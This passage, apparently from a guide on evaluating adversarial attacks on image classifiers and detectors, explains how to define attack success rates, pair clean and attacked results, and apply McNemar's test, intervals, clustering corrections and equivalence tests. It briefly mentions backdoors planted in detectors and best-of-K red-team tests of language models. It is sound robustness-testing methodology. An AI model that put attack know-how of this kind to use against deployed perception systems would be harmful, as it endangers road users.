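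The attack success rate for these photographs could be 20% or 16.1%, depending on which published definition one uses. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of successful adversarial examples by the number of all adversarial examples. This gives 20% if every attacked photograph counts as an adversarial example and every wrong answer as a success. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only the images that the model classifies correctly without the attack, which gives 16.1%.

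The second paper also reports an "adversarial accuracy", for which it attacks only the correctly classified images. In our example, the other 70 photographs would count as wrong by definition, so the adversarial accuracy would be 78%, compared with the attacked accuracy of 80% in the table. A tester who skips those 70 photographs also never sees a correction or a changed error.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulate reflectors that mislead a radar target-recognition system. They too count only inputs that the model gets right without the attack, but they calculate the rate for each class and average the results. Suppose 880 of our 930 correctly read signs are speed limits, with 110 flips (12.5%), and 50 are stop signs, with 40 flips (80%). The average over the two classes is 46%. This average makes sense if stop signs matter as much as speed limits, but it isn't comparable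 with the pooled rate of 16.1%.

The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second classifier reads only 600 of the clean signs correctly, and the sticker spoils 60 of those and corrects none. Its raw failure rate is 46%, compared with 20% for the first classifier, but its conditional rate is 10%, compared with 16.1%. The second classifier is much worse at reading signs but somewhat less affected by the sticker. A reader who found the 46% in one paper and the 16.1% in another, both called "attack success rate", would wrongly conclude that the sticker affects the second classifier more.

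Difficult views cause some failures even without a patch, so *AdvScene* (2026) reports raw success together with an "attack gain" meant to isolate the failures that the patch adds. If a tester computes such a gain by subtracting the failure rate without the patch from the failure rate with it, the result is the same as the 13-point accuracy drop.

People sometimes estimate the conditional rate from the two accuracies, by dividing the drop by the clean accuracy:

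$$\frac{(h+k)-(c+k)}{h+k} \;=\; \frac{h-c}{h+k} \;=\; \frac{130}{930} \;=\; 14.0\%.$$

This estimate is too low by $c/(h+k)$, or about 2.2 points here. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, needed it because they had only the attacked images for some attacks. For 36 image classifiers and 19 attacks where they had both clean and attacked images, the estimate was too low by 3.09 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93. They found that it still ranked the models consistently, so it may be good enough for ranking models when the clean images are missing.

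Even two conditional rates may not be comparable. Cinà and colleagues point out that some researchers report the success rate at a fixed budget, while others report the median size of the change an attack needs. A third option is to plot accuracy against budget and report the area under the curve, but that area depends on the clean accuracy at which the curve starts. Our second classifier would therefore look fragile only because it misreads many signs even without an attack.

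### Matching objects across a pair

A detector returns a list of boxes, so the tester first has to match the boxes in the clean list to those in the attacked list. For real objects, the tester does this by matching both sets of boxes to the annotated objects, using the same IoU threshold and allowing each box to match only one object. Every annotated pedestrian then has a clean result and an attacked result, which the tester can score with the same five outcomes used for the signs. If the detector misses a pedestrian without the attack and labels her "bicycle" under attack, the outcome is a changed error. In a physical test, people and cars move between passes, so each pass needs its own annotations, with the same identity number for the same object.

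To score invented objects, the tester compares the false boxes from the clean and attacked images. A false box that appears in the same place with the same label in both images is an ordinary error. One that appears only under attack counts as attack-induced, and one that appears only in the clean image counts as a correction. The tester should report these counts per image, separately from the misses.

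Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, counted missed and falsely detected objects separately. For each pair, they took two photographs in quick succession from a bridge over a road, one while a probe about 2 cm from the camera's cable emitted radio interference. The interference corrupts rows of the image and leaves coloured strips across it. On their 94 pairs, a YOLOv8 model fine-tuned for the scene missed 92 objects because of the attack and falsely detected 38, 34 of them as trucks. A fine-tuned Faster R-CNN missed 35 and falsely detected 3. The researchers suggest that YOLOv8 mistook the strips for parts of trucks. A system that brakes for trucks would behave very differently with these two detectors, and a single error total would not show why.

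The researchers produced these counts by manually removing errors that they did not attribute to the attack. They were right to try to exclude unrelated errors, but readers cannot check these judgements, and a fixed matching rule would give the same answer every time. They also fine-tuned the models on clean photographs, apparently from the same pairs they later tested, so the clean results probably overstate the models' performance.

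Success rates per image can also be confusing because papers define success differently. Suppose an attack hides one of the four pedestrians in each of ten images, or 25% of all the pedestrians. Zhang, Yang and colleagues count an image as a success if it shows at least one missed or invented object, so the success rate would be 100%. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper about backdoors planted in detectors, counts a disappearance only when the detector finds none of the objects of the target class, so the rate would be 0%. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists two further measures, both called "blind degree". One is the share of images with at least one confident detection, which would stay at 100%, and the other is the average number of confident detections per image, which would fall from 4 to 3.

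The scoring rule also has to suit the attack. Liang and colleagues ignored extra boxes as long as one fitted the person, which works for a patch meant to hide someone but would miss an attack that makes the detector report people who aren't there.

### Thresholds

The minimum confidence for a detection can decide whether an attack counts as a success. Suppose an attack lowers the confidence of a pedestrian's box from 0.55 to 0.45. With a minimum of 0.5, the detector finds the pedestrian in the clean image but misses her in the attacked one, so the attack succeeds. With a minimum of 0.4 it finds her in both images, and with 0.6 it misses her in both.

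In Liang and colleagues' test, the conditional success rate for GDINO-Tiny ranged from 4.5% to 81.2% depending on the minimum confidence, which also made a large difference for GDINO-Base. The rate for YOLO11s varied less, from 67.2% to 83.8%. The tester should use the minimum that the real product uses, fix it before looking at any attacked results, and apply it in both conditions. The report should also include results at a few other values. The IoU threshold should be handled the same way. A higher minimum makes it easier for an attack to hide real objects and harder for it to create false ones, so a vendor who can choose the minimum afterwards can make either kind of attack look weak.

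### Why a drop in average precision has no address

To calculate average precision for a class, a program pools the predicted boxes from all images and sorts them by confidence. Going down the list, it tracks recall (the share of real objects found so far) and precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct). For each level of recall, the usual version takes the highest precision at that level or any higher one, then averages these values.

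If a detector finds both pedestrians in a set of clean images and produces no false boxes, its average precision is 100%. If an attack hides one of them, precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and 0 after that, so average precision falls to 50%. An attack that hides neither pedestrian but adds two false boxes with higher confidence than the real ones also reduces average precision to 50%, because only half of the boxes are correct by the time the list has reached both pedestrians. The false boxes may even be in a different image from the pedestrians, because the calculation pools all the images. The 50-point drop therefore can't be traced to a particular object.

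Average precision can also stay the same when an attack has a large effect. Suppose the detector found the two pedestrians with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and an attack halves these to 0.45 and 0.40. The order of the boxes has not changed, so average precision is still 100%, but a product that ignores boxes below 0.5 would now miss both pedestrians.

In the electromagnetic study, the two kinds of measure gave very different results. On 85 pairs from an older dataset, which show traffic pictures replayed on a monitor, the standard YOLOv8 model's mAP fell from 28.5% to 26.8%. Yet the researchers counted 74 missed and 24 invented objects, and they rated the attack successful in 86.7% of the images. Part of the gap comes from their rule that one error in an image counts as a success. But someone who read only the mAP figures would think the attack had hardly worked.

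### Right answers that the system no longer accepts

Many systems act on an answer only if its confidence reaches a set level. Suppose the sign reader passes a speed limit to the car only if its confidence is at least 0.8. The sticker may leave the answer correct but lower its confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, so the car receives no reading. If this happens in 90 of the 780 pairs with retained correctness, the car loses 90 correct readings, but none of the six figures above changes.

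Acceptance matters for the harmful flips too. If the classifier is wrong with a confidence of 0.5, the car gets no speed limit and may fall back on its map, but a wrong answer at 0.9 is accepted and reaches the car. The tester should therefore count separately how many accepted right answers become wrong but are still accepted, and how many stay right but are no longer accepted.

Wei and colleagues use two images to show why totals cannot supply these counts. Both images belong to the same class, and the system accepts answers at 0.8 or above. In the clean condition it gets both right, one with a confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.6. In the altered condition it gets one right at 0.6 and one wrong at 0.8. Without the link between the two conditions, there are two possible stories:

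| | Clean answer at 0.9 (accepted) | Clean answer at 0.6 (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| First possibility | Stays right at 0.6, loses acceptance | Becomes wrong at 0.8, accepted |
| Second possibility | Becomes wrong at 0.8, accepted | Stays right at 0.6, still rejected |

Each possibility has one retained correct answer and one harmful flip, so even the full table of five outcomes is the same for both. But in the first, the system loses a reading it would have used, and in the second, it replaces a good reading with a bad one.

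### Which published counts are enough

Wei and colleagues then asked what a reader can work out from a paper that publishes all its clean results and all its altered results as two unlinked lists, with or without some counts of paired outcomes. They tested 44 image classifiers on digitally corrupted photographs and on photographs that a camera had recaptured from a screen or a print. The study did not include attacks, but its result is arithmetic and so holds for any two such lists.

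| What the reader wants to know | What the paper has to publish |
|---|---|
| How often the system accepts a wrong answer in the altered condition | The altered results alone, which give the exact value |
| How often a right answer stays right but loses acceptance | For each class, the number right in both conditions, which gives limits |
| The average loss of confidence among answers right in both conditions | The same |
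| How often a right, accepted answer becomes a wrong, accepted one | All five counts for each class, which can give narrower limits than the number right in both |

Publishing the other four counts would not tighten the limits in the second and third rows, because a reader can exchange one correct clean result for another of the same class, and one correct altered result for another, without changing any of the five counts. Details about the wrong answers therefore don't show which correct answers belong together. The last row also depends on the wrong answers, so it helps to know whether they persisted or changed.

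These limits are often too wide to be of much use. For one classifier and one way of recapturing prints, the five counts showed only that between 19.0% and 26.0% of the images stayed correctly classified but were no longer accepted. The share calculated from the linked records was 23.2%. The five counts left this share uncertain in 422 of 450 combinations of classifier and condition.

Reporting only accuracies is worse. On the main set of corrupted images, the overall accuracies on clean and altered images left the share of images right in both conditions uncertain by 23 percentage points on average. Separate accuracies for each of the 1,000 classes reduced that to 14 points. The share of images that actually changed between right and wrong was also about 14%. That share is twice as uncertain as the share right in both, because it equals the sum of the two accuracies minus twice the share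 right in both. A paper can avoid this uncertainty by publishing the links.

### Using pairs to choose physical tests

Linked records can also help a team with a limited budget decide which images to test physically. Wei and colleagues took the images that each model classified correctly when clean and ran 18 corrupted versions of each through the model. They averaged the probability the model gave to the correct class and treated the images with the lowest averages as the riskiest. Then they checked how many of the failures on recaptured images a team would find by testing only the riskiest 20%.

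| Ranking | Mild screen recaptures | Mild print recaptures |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 18 corrupted versions | 67% | 45% |
| Average over 18 ordinary changes, such as small shifts and rotations | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |

The ranking depends on each image having its own score. Giving each image the score of another image of the same class reduced the ranking to only a little better than chance.

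"Mild" means recapture conditions in which the models still averaged at least 40% accuracy. In the harsher conditions, the method found between 20% and 27% of failures, hardly more than a random choice would. This is partly because nearly everything fails in the harshest conditions, so no choice of 20% could contain much more than 20% of the failures. All the results come from one pool of images, models and cameras, and the budget does not count running the models on the corrupted versions. The researchers first explored the method on the images they used to evaluate it, but it did about as well on the other half of the pool. The labels on the recaptured images still need a human check.

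It is an open question whether the method would find images vulnerable to an attack, because an optimised patch may not succeed on the images that blur or noise makes difficult. A team that selects risky images would also overstate the system's failure rate if it reported the rate for those images as the system's. For example, if 167 of 1,000 images fail and the riskiest 200 contain 67% of those failures, then about 112 of the 200 fail, a rate of 56% compared with 17% for the whole set.

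### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is one row for each pair, or for each object if the system is a detector. Two rows for the sign reader might look like this, with confidences in brackets:

| Photograph | True sign | Clean | Grey control | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | 30 km/h | 30 (0.91) | 30 (0.88) | 80 (0.84) |
| 0413 | Stop | Stop (0.95) | Stop (0.90) | Stop (0.71) |

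The first row is a harmful flip to an accepted wrong answer, and the second is a right answer that is no longer accepted. A reader can use a file of such rows to calculate every figure in this section under any definition, including a conditional rate based on the grey control. For a detector, each row also needs the box coordinates, and false boxes need their own rows. A thousand rows fit in a small spreadsheet, so length is not a good reason to leave them out.

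Some things do not fit in the rows:

- The settings: the model and software versions, the thresholds for confidence, IoU and acceptance, the rule for matching boxes, and the treatment of runs that gave no answer.
- The attack itself: its code, budget and number of steps, and the patch file or the altered images. If the patch would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the rows can still go out without it.
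- The random seeds for the attack, the simulator and any sampling by the model. Wei and colleagues did not keep the seeds for their individual corrupted images, so someone who regenerates the images from the instructions may get slightly different pixels.
- Every denominator. For the sign reader these are the 1,000 pairs, the 930 that were right when clean, and the number that were right with the grey control. A detector test needs the number of objects as well as the number of images. The tester should also state how many pairs dropped out before scoring and why, since a conditional rate of 16.1% means little if 400 awkward photographs disappeared first.

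## Estimating the effect and its uncertainty

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 400 scenes, each from a different place and each with one pedestrian, once clean and once with an adversarial patch. The results divide as follows:

| | Found under attack | Missed under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found when clean | 342 | 18 | 360 |
| Missed when clean | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

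The detection rate falls from 90% to 87%. A different 400 scenes of the same kind would give a slightly different figure, so the tester needs to know how much of the 3-point drop could be due to chance.

### Why pairing gains precision

If a tester ignores the pairing and treats the clean and attacked results as two independent groups of 400, the difference between the groups has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of about 2.3 points, and the p-value is 0.18. This means that if the patch had no effect on the detection rate, chance would still produce a gap of at least 3 points in either direction 18% of the time.

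That calculation allows for a risk that this test doesn't run. With two separate groups, the attacked one might happen to contain more pedestrians who are far away or half hidden. Here both conditions use the same pedestrians, so a hard scene counts against both. Let $A$ be 1 if the detector finds the pedestrian when clean and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ be the same for the attacked run. The variance of the difference for one pair is

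$$\text{Var}(A-B)=\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)=0.090+0.113-0.144=0.059.$$

Without the covariance term it would be 0.203, so an unpaired test would need about 3.4 times as many scenes in each condition to be as precise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) uses the same formula to compare two language models on the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data. Pairing improves precision whenever the two sets of results tend to agree on which cases are hard.

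### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, published in 1947, is the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. It uses only the 24 discordant pairs, those whose two results differ, because the other 376 carry no information about which condition is worse.

If the patch has no effect, the labels "clean" and "attacked" are interchangeable, and a discordant pair is as likely to be a correction as a harmful flip. The number of harmful flips $h$ then behaves like the number of heads in $h+c$ tosses of a fair coin, where $c$ is the number of corrections. That number has mean $(h+c)/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{h+c}/2$, so the distance from the mean in standard deviations is

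$$z=\frac{h-\tfrac{1}{2}(h+c)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{h+c}}=\frac{h-c}{\sqrt{h+c}}=\frac{12}{\sqrt{24}}=2.45.$$

On a normal curve this gives a p-value of 0.014. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly and doubles the result to cover both directions:

$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{6}\binom{24}{i}\frac{1}{2^{24}}=\frac{2\times 190{,}051}{16{,}777{,}216}=0.023.$$

Analyzing the same 400 scenes as pairs therefore gives a p-value of about 0.02, compared with 0.18 when they are treated as independent groups. If the misses in the two conditions were unrelated, we would expect about 47 harmful flips and 35 corrections, and McNemar's test would also give about 0.18.

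Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious. They calculated false alarm rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true effect. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of such cases, but the exact test averaged only 2.0%, so it misses real effects more often than necessary. The normal approximation averaged 4.3% and went slightly over 5% in 29% of the scenarios. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For our example it gives a p-value of 0.015. Any of the three is defensible if the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

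The p-value measures evidence about whether the patch would lower the detection rate across the wider set of scenes from which these 400 came. No test is needed to show that the patch caused the 18 misses, because the detector is deterministic and the images are stored. The test detects only an imbalance between harmful flips and corrections, so an attack that causes 20 of each gives a p-value of 1.

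### An interval for the difference

A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value because it shows how large the effect might be. For paired results, the simple 95% interval is

$$\frac{h-c}{n}\;\pm\;1.96\times\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{h+c-\frac{(h-c)^2}{n}},$$

which gives 0.6 to 5.4 points here. The unpaired interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points.

The simple formula, known as the Wald interval, fails when there are few flips. With no flips, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the tester had proved that the attack never works. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* reviews comparisons of better methods for paired differences, in which Tango's method did well. Tango's method gives 0.7 to 5.7 points for our example, so the choice of method hardly matters with 24 discordant pairs.

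The conditional attack success rate needs its own interval. The rate is 18 out of 360, or 5%, and Wilson's method, which is standard for single proportions, gives an interval of 3.2% to 7.8%.

### How many pairs to collect

Before the test, the tester should choose the smallest drop worth detecting, $\delta$, and estimate the share of pairs that will be discordant, $\psi$. A test at the 5% level then has an 80% chance of detecting that drop with about

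$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. This chance is called the power of the test. If 6% of pairs are discordant and the drop is 3 points, the formula gives about 520 pairs. Our test had only 400, so its power was about 69%, and the tester was a little lucky to get a clear result.

| Discordant pairs | Pairs needed to detect a 3-point drop |
|---|---|
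| 3% (no corrections) | 260 |
| 6% | 520 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 20% | 1,740 |

An unpaired test of 90% against 87% would need about 1,770 scenes in each condition. If the drop is halved to 1.5 points and 6% of pairs are still discordant, the requirement for the paired test rises to about 2,090 pairs. A small pilot can estimate $\psi$, and running the clean scenes twice shows how much of it is noise.

### Correlated frames

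All these formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. Suppose a tester films 20 scenes of 500 frames each, with and without a sticker that has no effect. In one scene, a cloud covers the sun between the two passes, and the detector misses the pedestrian in all 500 attacked frames. Nothing changes in the other 19 scenes. With 500 harmful flips and no corrections, McNemar's test on the frames gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵⁰, even though one cloud caused all the flips.

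The effective number of independent observations depends on the within-scene correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if two frames from the same scene are no more alike than two from different scenes, and 1 if all the frames in a scene give the same result. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction for groups of equal size $m$, which divides the number of observations by $1+\rho(m-1)$. With a correlation of 0.9,

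$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{10{,}000}{1+0.9\times 499}\approx 22.$$

A frame-by-frame interval would be about 21 times too narrow. Filming the same scenes at a higher frame rate would not help, since even a million frames from these 20 scenes would be worth about 22 observations. A hundred scenes with ten frames each would be worth 110, from a tenth of the footage. (In a paired test, the relevant correlation is that of the difference between the clean and attacked results, which may be lower than that of the results themselves.)

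Correlation also matters in other kinds of test. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, when the calculation accounted for correlation between questions about the same passage.

The simplest remedy is to resample whole scenes, a form of bootstrapping. The tester draws 20 scenes at random from the original 20, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester keeps all the frames of each drawn scene, in both conditions, and recalculates the drop. After repeating this several thousand times, the tester takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

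There is also a version of McNemar's test for grouped pairs, by Durkalski and colleagues, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses for survey answers from patients and their relatives. For each scene $k$, let $d_k$ be the harmful flips minus the corrections, divided by the number of frames. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2}.$$

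In the cloud example, one $d_k$ is 1 and the rest are 0, so the statistic is 1. The p-value is 0.32, so the false effect is no longer statistically significant.

Neither method can make up for having very few scenes. If the attack does nothing, performance in each scene is about equally likely to come out better or worse, and three scenes will all change in the same direction 25% of the time. That chance falls below 5% only with six or more scenes.

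*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) runs into this limit in a study of printed patterns on parked vehicles seen from above. The study rightly resamples vehicles instead of separate views, but it uses seven vehicles to optimise the patterns, which leaves only three for the test. With three vehicles, the usual method gives a 95% interval that runs from the least affected vehicle to the most affected, so it excludes zero whenever the effect has the same sign on all three. The paper describes such intervals as conservative and a failure to exclude zero as weak evidence of absence. It is right about the weak evidence, but the intervals are not conservative for a claim about vehicles in general, because the false alarm rate could be 25% instead of 5%.

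### Unequal attempts

Suppose a system fails on 5% of runs by chance, whether or not an attacker is present. The tester runs each scene once clean and ten times under attack, and counts the attack as successful if any of the ten runs fails. A completely useless attack will then appear to succeed in

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}=40\%$$

of scenes, compared with a clean failure rate of 5%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch in published tests of language models, which compared the best of many attempts with one method to a single attempt with another. When they repeated the unaltered requests many times, the success rate approached that of much more elaborate attacks. They recommend that anyone who reports the best of $K$ attempts also report a baseline with $K$ attempts.

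A scene that is run ten times under attack also needs ten clean runs. The tester can then compare the average failure rates, or the share of scenes with at least one failure in ten runs. The second comparison is relevant when an attacker can keep trying. If the attack raises the failure rate per run from 5% to 8%, the chance of at least one failure in ten runs rises from 40% to 57%.

A tester who tries five patches on each scene and keeps the most damaging result has made five attempts. A system that randomly fails 5% of runs will fail at least one of the five in 23% of scenes, even if the patches have no effect. The tester should use those runs only to choose a patch for each scene, then run the chosen patch again and score the new run. That score can be fairly compared with the score from a single fresh clean run.

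### Scenes chosen for one clean success

A conditional attack success rate can also mislead when the system is noisy, because one correct output on the clean scene doesn't show that the system reliably gets that scene right.

Suppose the system succeeds 99% of the time on half the scenes and 70% of the time on the other half. If a tester runs 1,000 such scenes twice with no attack at all, the expected results are:

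| | Second run right | Second run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First run right | 735 | 110 |
| First run wrong | 110 | 45 |

Of the 845 scenes that pass the first run, 110 (13%) fail the second. If the tester had added a patch with no effect to the second run, the conditional attack success rate would have been 13%.

McNemar's test on all 1,000 scenes would avoid this error, because the 110 false corrections balance the 110 false harmful flips. The error comes from selecting only the scenes that passed, which discards the corrections. This is a form of regression to the mean, in which cases selected for a good result tend to do worse the next time.

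The remedy is to select the scenes with one clean run and use a second clean run on those scenes as the baseline. If 20% of the selected scenes fail under attack and 13% fail on the second clean run, the attack has added 7 percentage points to the failure rate. Requiring more clean successes for selection reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After ten consecutive successes, the chance of a failure on the next clean run is still 1.9%. This rule also discards 97% of the scenes with a 70% success rate, which are borderline cases that an attack test should keep.

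### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of uncertainty in tests of language models: prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the prediction noise. In perception tests, the equivalents are variation between runs of the same scene and variation from the choice of scenes.

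Wang compared thousands of pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, prediction noise (variation between repeated answers to the same question) was usually larger than data noise (variation from the choice of questions). On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. Averaging may also help when testing a vision-language model that samples its answers. A deterministic classifier has no prediction noise on stored images, so repeated runs would not reduce the uncertainty.

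The benefit of additional repeats shrinks quickly. In an example by Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the model's score by a third and four reduce it by half. Reducing it by more than two thirds requires more questions, no matter how many times each one is repeated.

The tester should average the repeats within each scene and treat each scene as one observation, because ten runs of 100 scenes are not 1,000 independent results. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that uses decades-old methods to do these paired and clustered calculations for language models. The tester should not lower the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are, just to make the test less noisy. Miller points out that this changes the model's behaviour and can increase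 the variation between questions.

### Claims of no effect

A large p-value does not show that an attack is harmless. Suppose 100 pairs contain five harmful flips and one correction. The exact p-value is 0.22, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −1 to 9 points. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the general mistake as treating a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence of no difference.

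An attack can have an effect even if it flips none of the tested scenes. If it flips a share $r$ of scenes, the probability of no flips in 300 independent scenes is $(1-r)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is 0.99%, so 300 pairs without a flip still allow a rate of nearly 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule of three, a shortcut that doctors use for side effects. After no events in $n$ cases, the upper 95% limit on the event rate is about $3/n$. A limit of 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 scenes without a flip. If the 300 pairs are frames from only 20 scenes, and the frames within each scene all behave alike, the limit is 14%.

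Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answer. This result is only about 1.3 times as likely with a harm rate of 0.05% as with one of 0.1%, so it barely helps to decide between the two rates. The same arithmetic applies to scenes. A weak attack can also produce no failures against a vulnerable system.

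To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the tester needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure. The tester first fixes a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one against a drop as large as the margin and one against an equally large rise. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Suppose the margin is 1 point, and 2,000 pairs contain 24 harmful flips and 20 corrections. The drop is 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.3 to 0.7, so the test supports equivalence.

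The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the results. The original 400 pairs give a 90% interval of 1.0 to 5.0 points, so a vendor who chose a margin of 6 points afterwards could call the conditions equivalent, even though McNemar's test finds a drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its bounds in advance and also compares two samples from the same model. The true difference between those samples is zero, so any difference the method detects is a false alarm.

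If only harm matters, the tester can drop the test against an improvement, which leaves a noninferiority test. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used one to check that replacing a human reader with AI did not make screening worse by more than a preset margin of 5 percentage points. With a margin on the net drop, corrections can still offset harmful flips, as they did for 24 flips in the example with 2,000 pairs. A security claim therefore also needs a limit on harmful flips.

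### Many attacks and many models

Testing 12 attacks on five models produces 60 p-values. If no attack has any effect and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, about three of the 60 will look significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 95%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real effects. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Suppose four attacks give these results:

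| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Passes Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.023 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 0.300 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | No |

Our patch's exact p-value of 0.023 is significant here after Holm's correction but not after Bonferroni's. If it had been the smallest of 60 p-values, it would have failed both, because the threshold would have been 0.0008. The count has to include every attack the tester tried, even those left out of the report. A tester with one main question can avoid most of the correction by naming that comparison in advance and labelling the rest as exploratory.

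*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* compares five language models on the same 100 questions about orthodontics. It first uses Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two sets of matched results, as an overall test of whether any of the models differ. It then uses pairwise McNemar tests with Holm's correction to identify which ones differ. A tester could use the same sequence to compare one detector's results under a clean condition, a grey control and several patches.

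To compare how much an attack harms two models, the tester calculates each model's change on every scene, subtracts one model's change from the other's, and finds the interval for the average difference. Suppose the patch causes 18 harmful flips and 6 corrections on model A (p = 0.02), and 14 harmful flips and 6 corrections on model B (p = 0.12). The drops are 3 points and 2 points. If the flips fall on unrelated scenes, the 95% interval for the difference between the drops runs from about −2 to 4 points, so these results don't show that the patch works on A but not on B.

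## Testing across distance, light and weather

Suppose a team films an adversarial patch late in the afternoon, with the sun shining into the camera, and compares the result with clean footage from noon. The detector misses 2% of pedestrians in the clean footage and 55% in the attacked footage. The 53-point gap combines the effects of the patch and the glare, and no statistical method can separate them afterwards.

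A crossed design avoids this by running every environmental condition both clean and attacked. With invented miss rates, the full set of results might look like this:

| | Clean | Attacked | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
| Glare | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Added by glare | 28 points | 43 points | |

Glare alone adds 28 points and the patch alone adds 10. Together they add 53, 15 more than their sum, and statisticians call this excess an interaction. The team in the example saw only the top left and bottom right cells. If it had filmed the clean runs in glare and the attacked runs in daylight, it would have compared 30% with 12% and concluded that the patch helps the detector.

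Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring an average effect. If half the pairs are in daylight and half in glare, and results vary about equally in both, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is twice that of their average. Estimating the difference as precisely as the average therefore takes about four times as many pairs.

### Does glare make the attack worse?

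In the example, the answer depends on how the tester measures the attack's effect.

| Measure | Daylight | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Added misses | 10 points | 25 points |
| Attacked miss rate divided by clean miss rate | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Attacked odds of a miss divided by clean odds | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Lowest possible conditional attack success rate | 10.2% | 35.7% |

The odds of a miss are the misses divided by the detections. They rise from 2/98 to 12/88 in daylight and from 30/70 to 55/45 in glare. The last row assumes that the attack corrects no errors, so the harmful flips are 10 of 98 detections in daylight and 25 of 70 in glare.

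If the effects of glare and the patch added up, the miss rate with both would be 40%. If each multiplied the odds of a miss by a fixed factor, it would be 74%. The observed 55% is above the first prediction and below the second, so whether the combination is worse than expected depends on the scale. The ratio of miss rates is also limited in glare, because the system already misses 30% of pedestrians without the patch, so the patch can multiply that rate by at most 3.3.

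A simple model shows how the measures can disagree. In this model, the detector gives each pedestrian a score and misses those below a cut-off, and the scores follow a bell curve of the same width in every condition. The miss rates imply that the patch lowers scores by 0.88 standard deviations in daylight but only 0.65 in glare. The patch still causes more misses in glare because glare has already lowered many pedestrians' scores close to the cut-off, so a small further drop is enough for the detector to miss them.

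The added misses are the right measure for estimating harm, since the patch hides 250 more pedestrians per thousand in glare and 100 more in daylight. The odds ratio may be more useful to someone studying how the patch acts on the model. A report that gives all four miss rates lets readers calculate either measure.

### Conditions in which the clean system already fails

An attack can only cause a miss where the system would otherwise have detected something. If a detector misses 95% of pedestrians in thick fog, a test with 200 pedestrians contains about ten detections that the attack could prevent. Even if it prevents none of them, the conditional attack success rate could be as high as 26%, so the test provides almost no information about the attack, though it provides a lot about how the detector performs in fog.

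Clean failure rates can vary widely with the weather. *AdvSerial* (2026) presents a patch against pedestrian detectors mounted on roadside infrastructure and reports results for five kinds of weather. In the clean row, where there is no attack, the "attack success rate" ranges from 5.56% to 30.56%.

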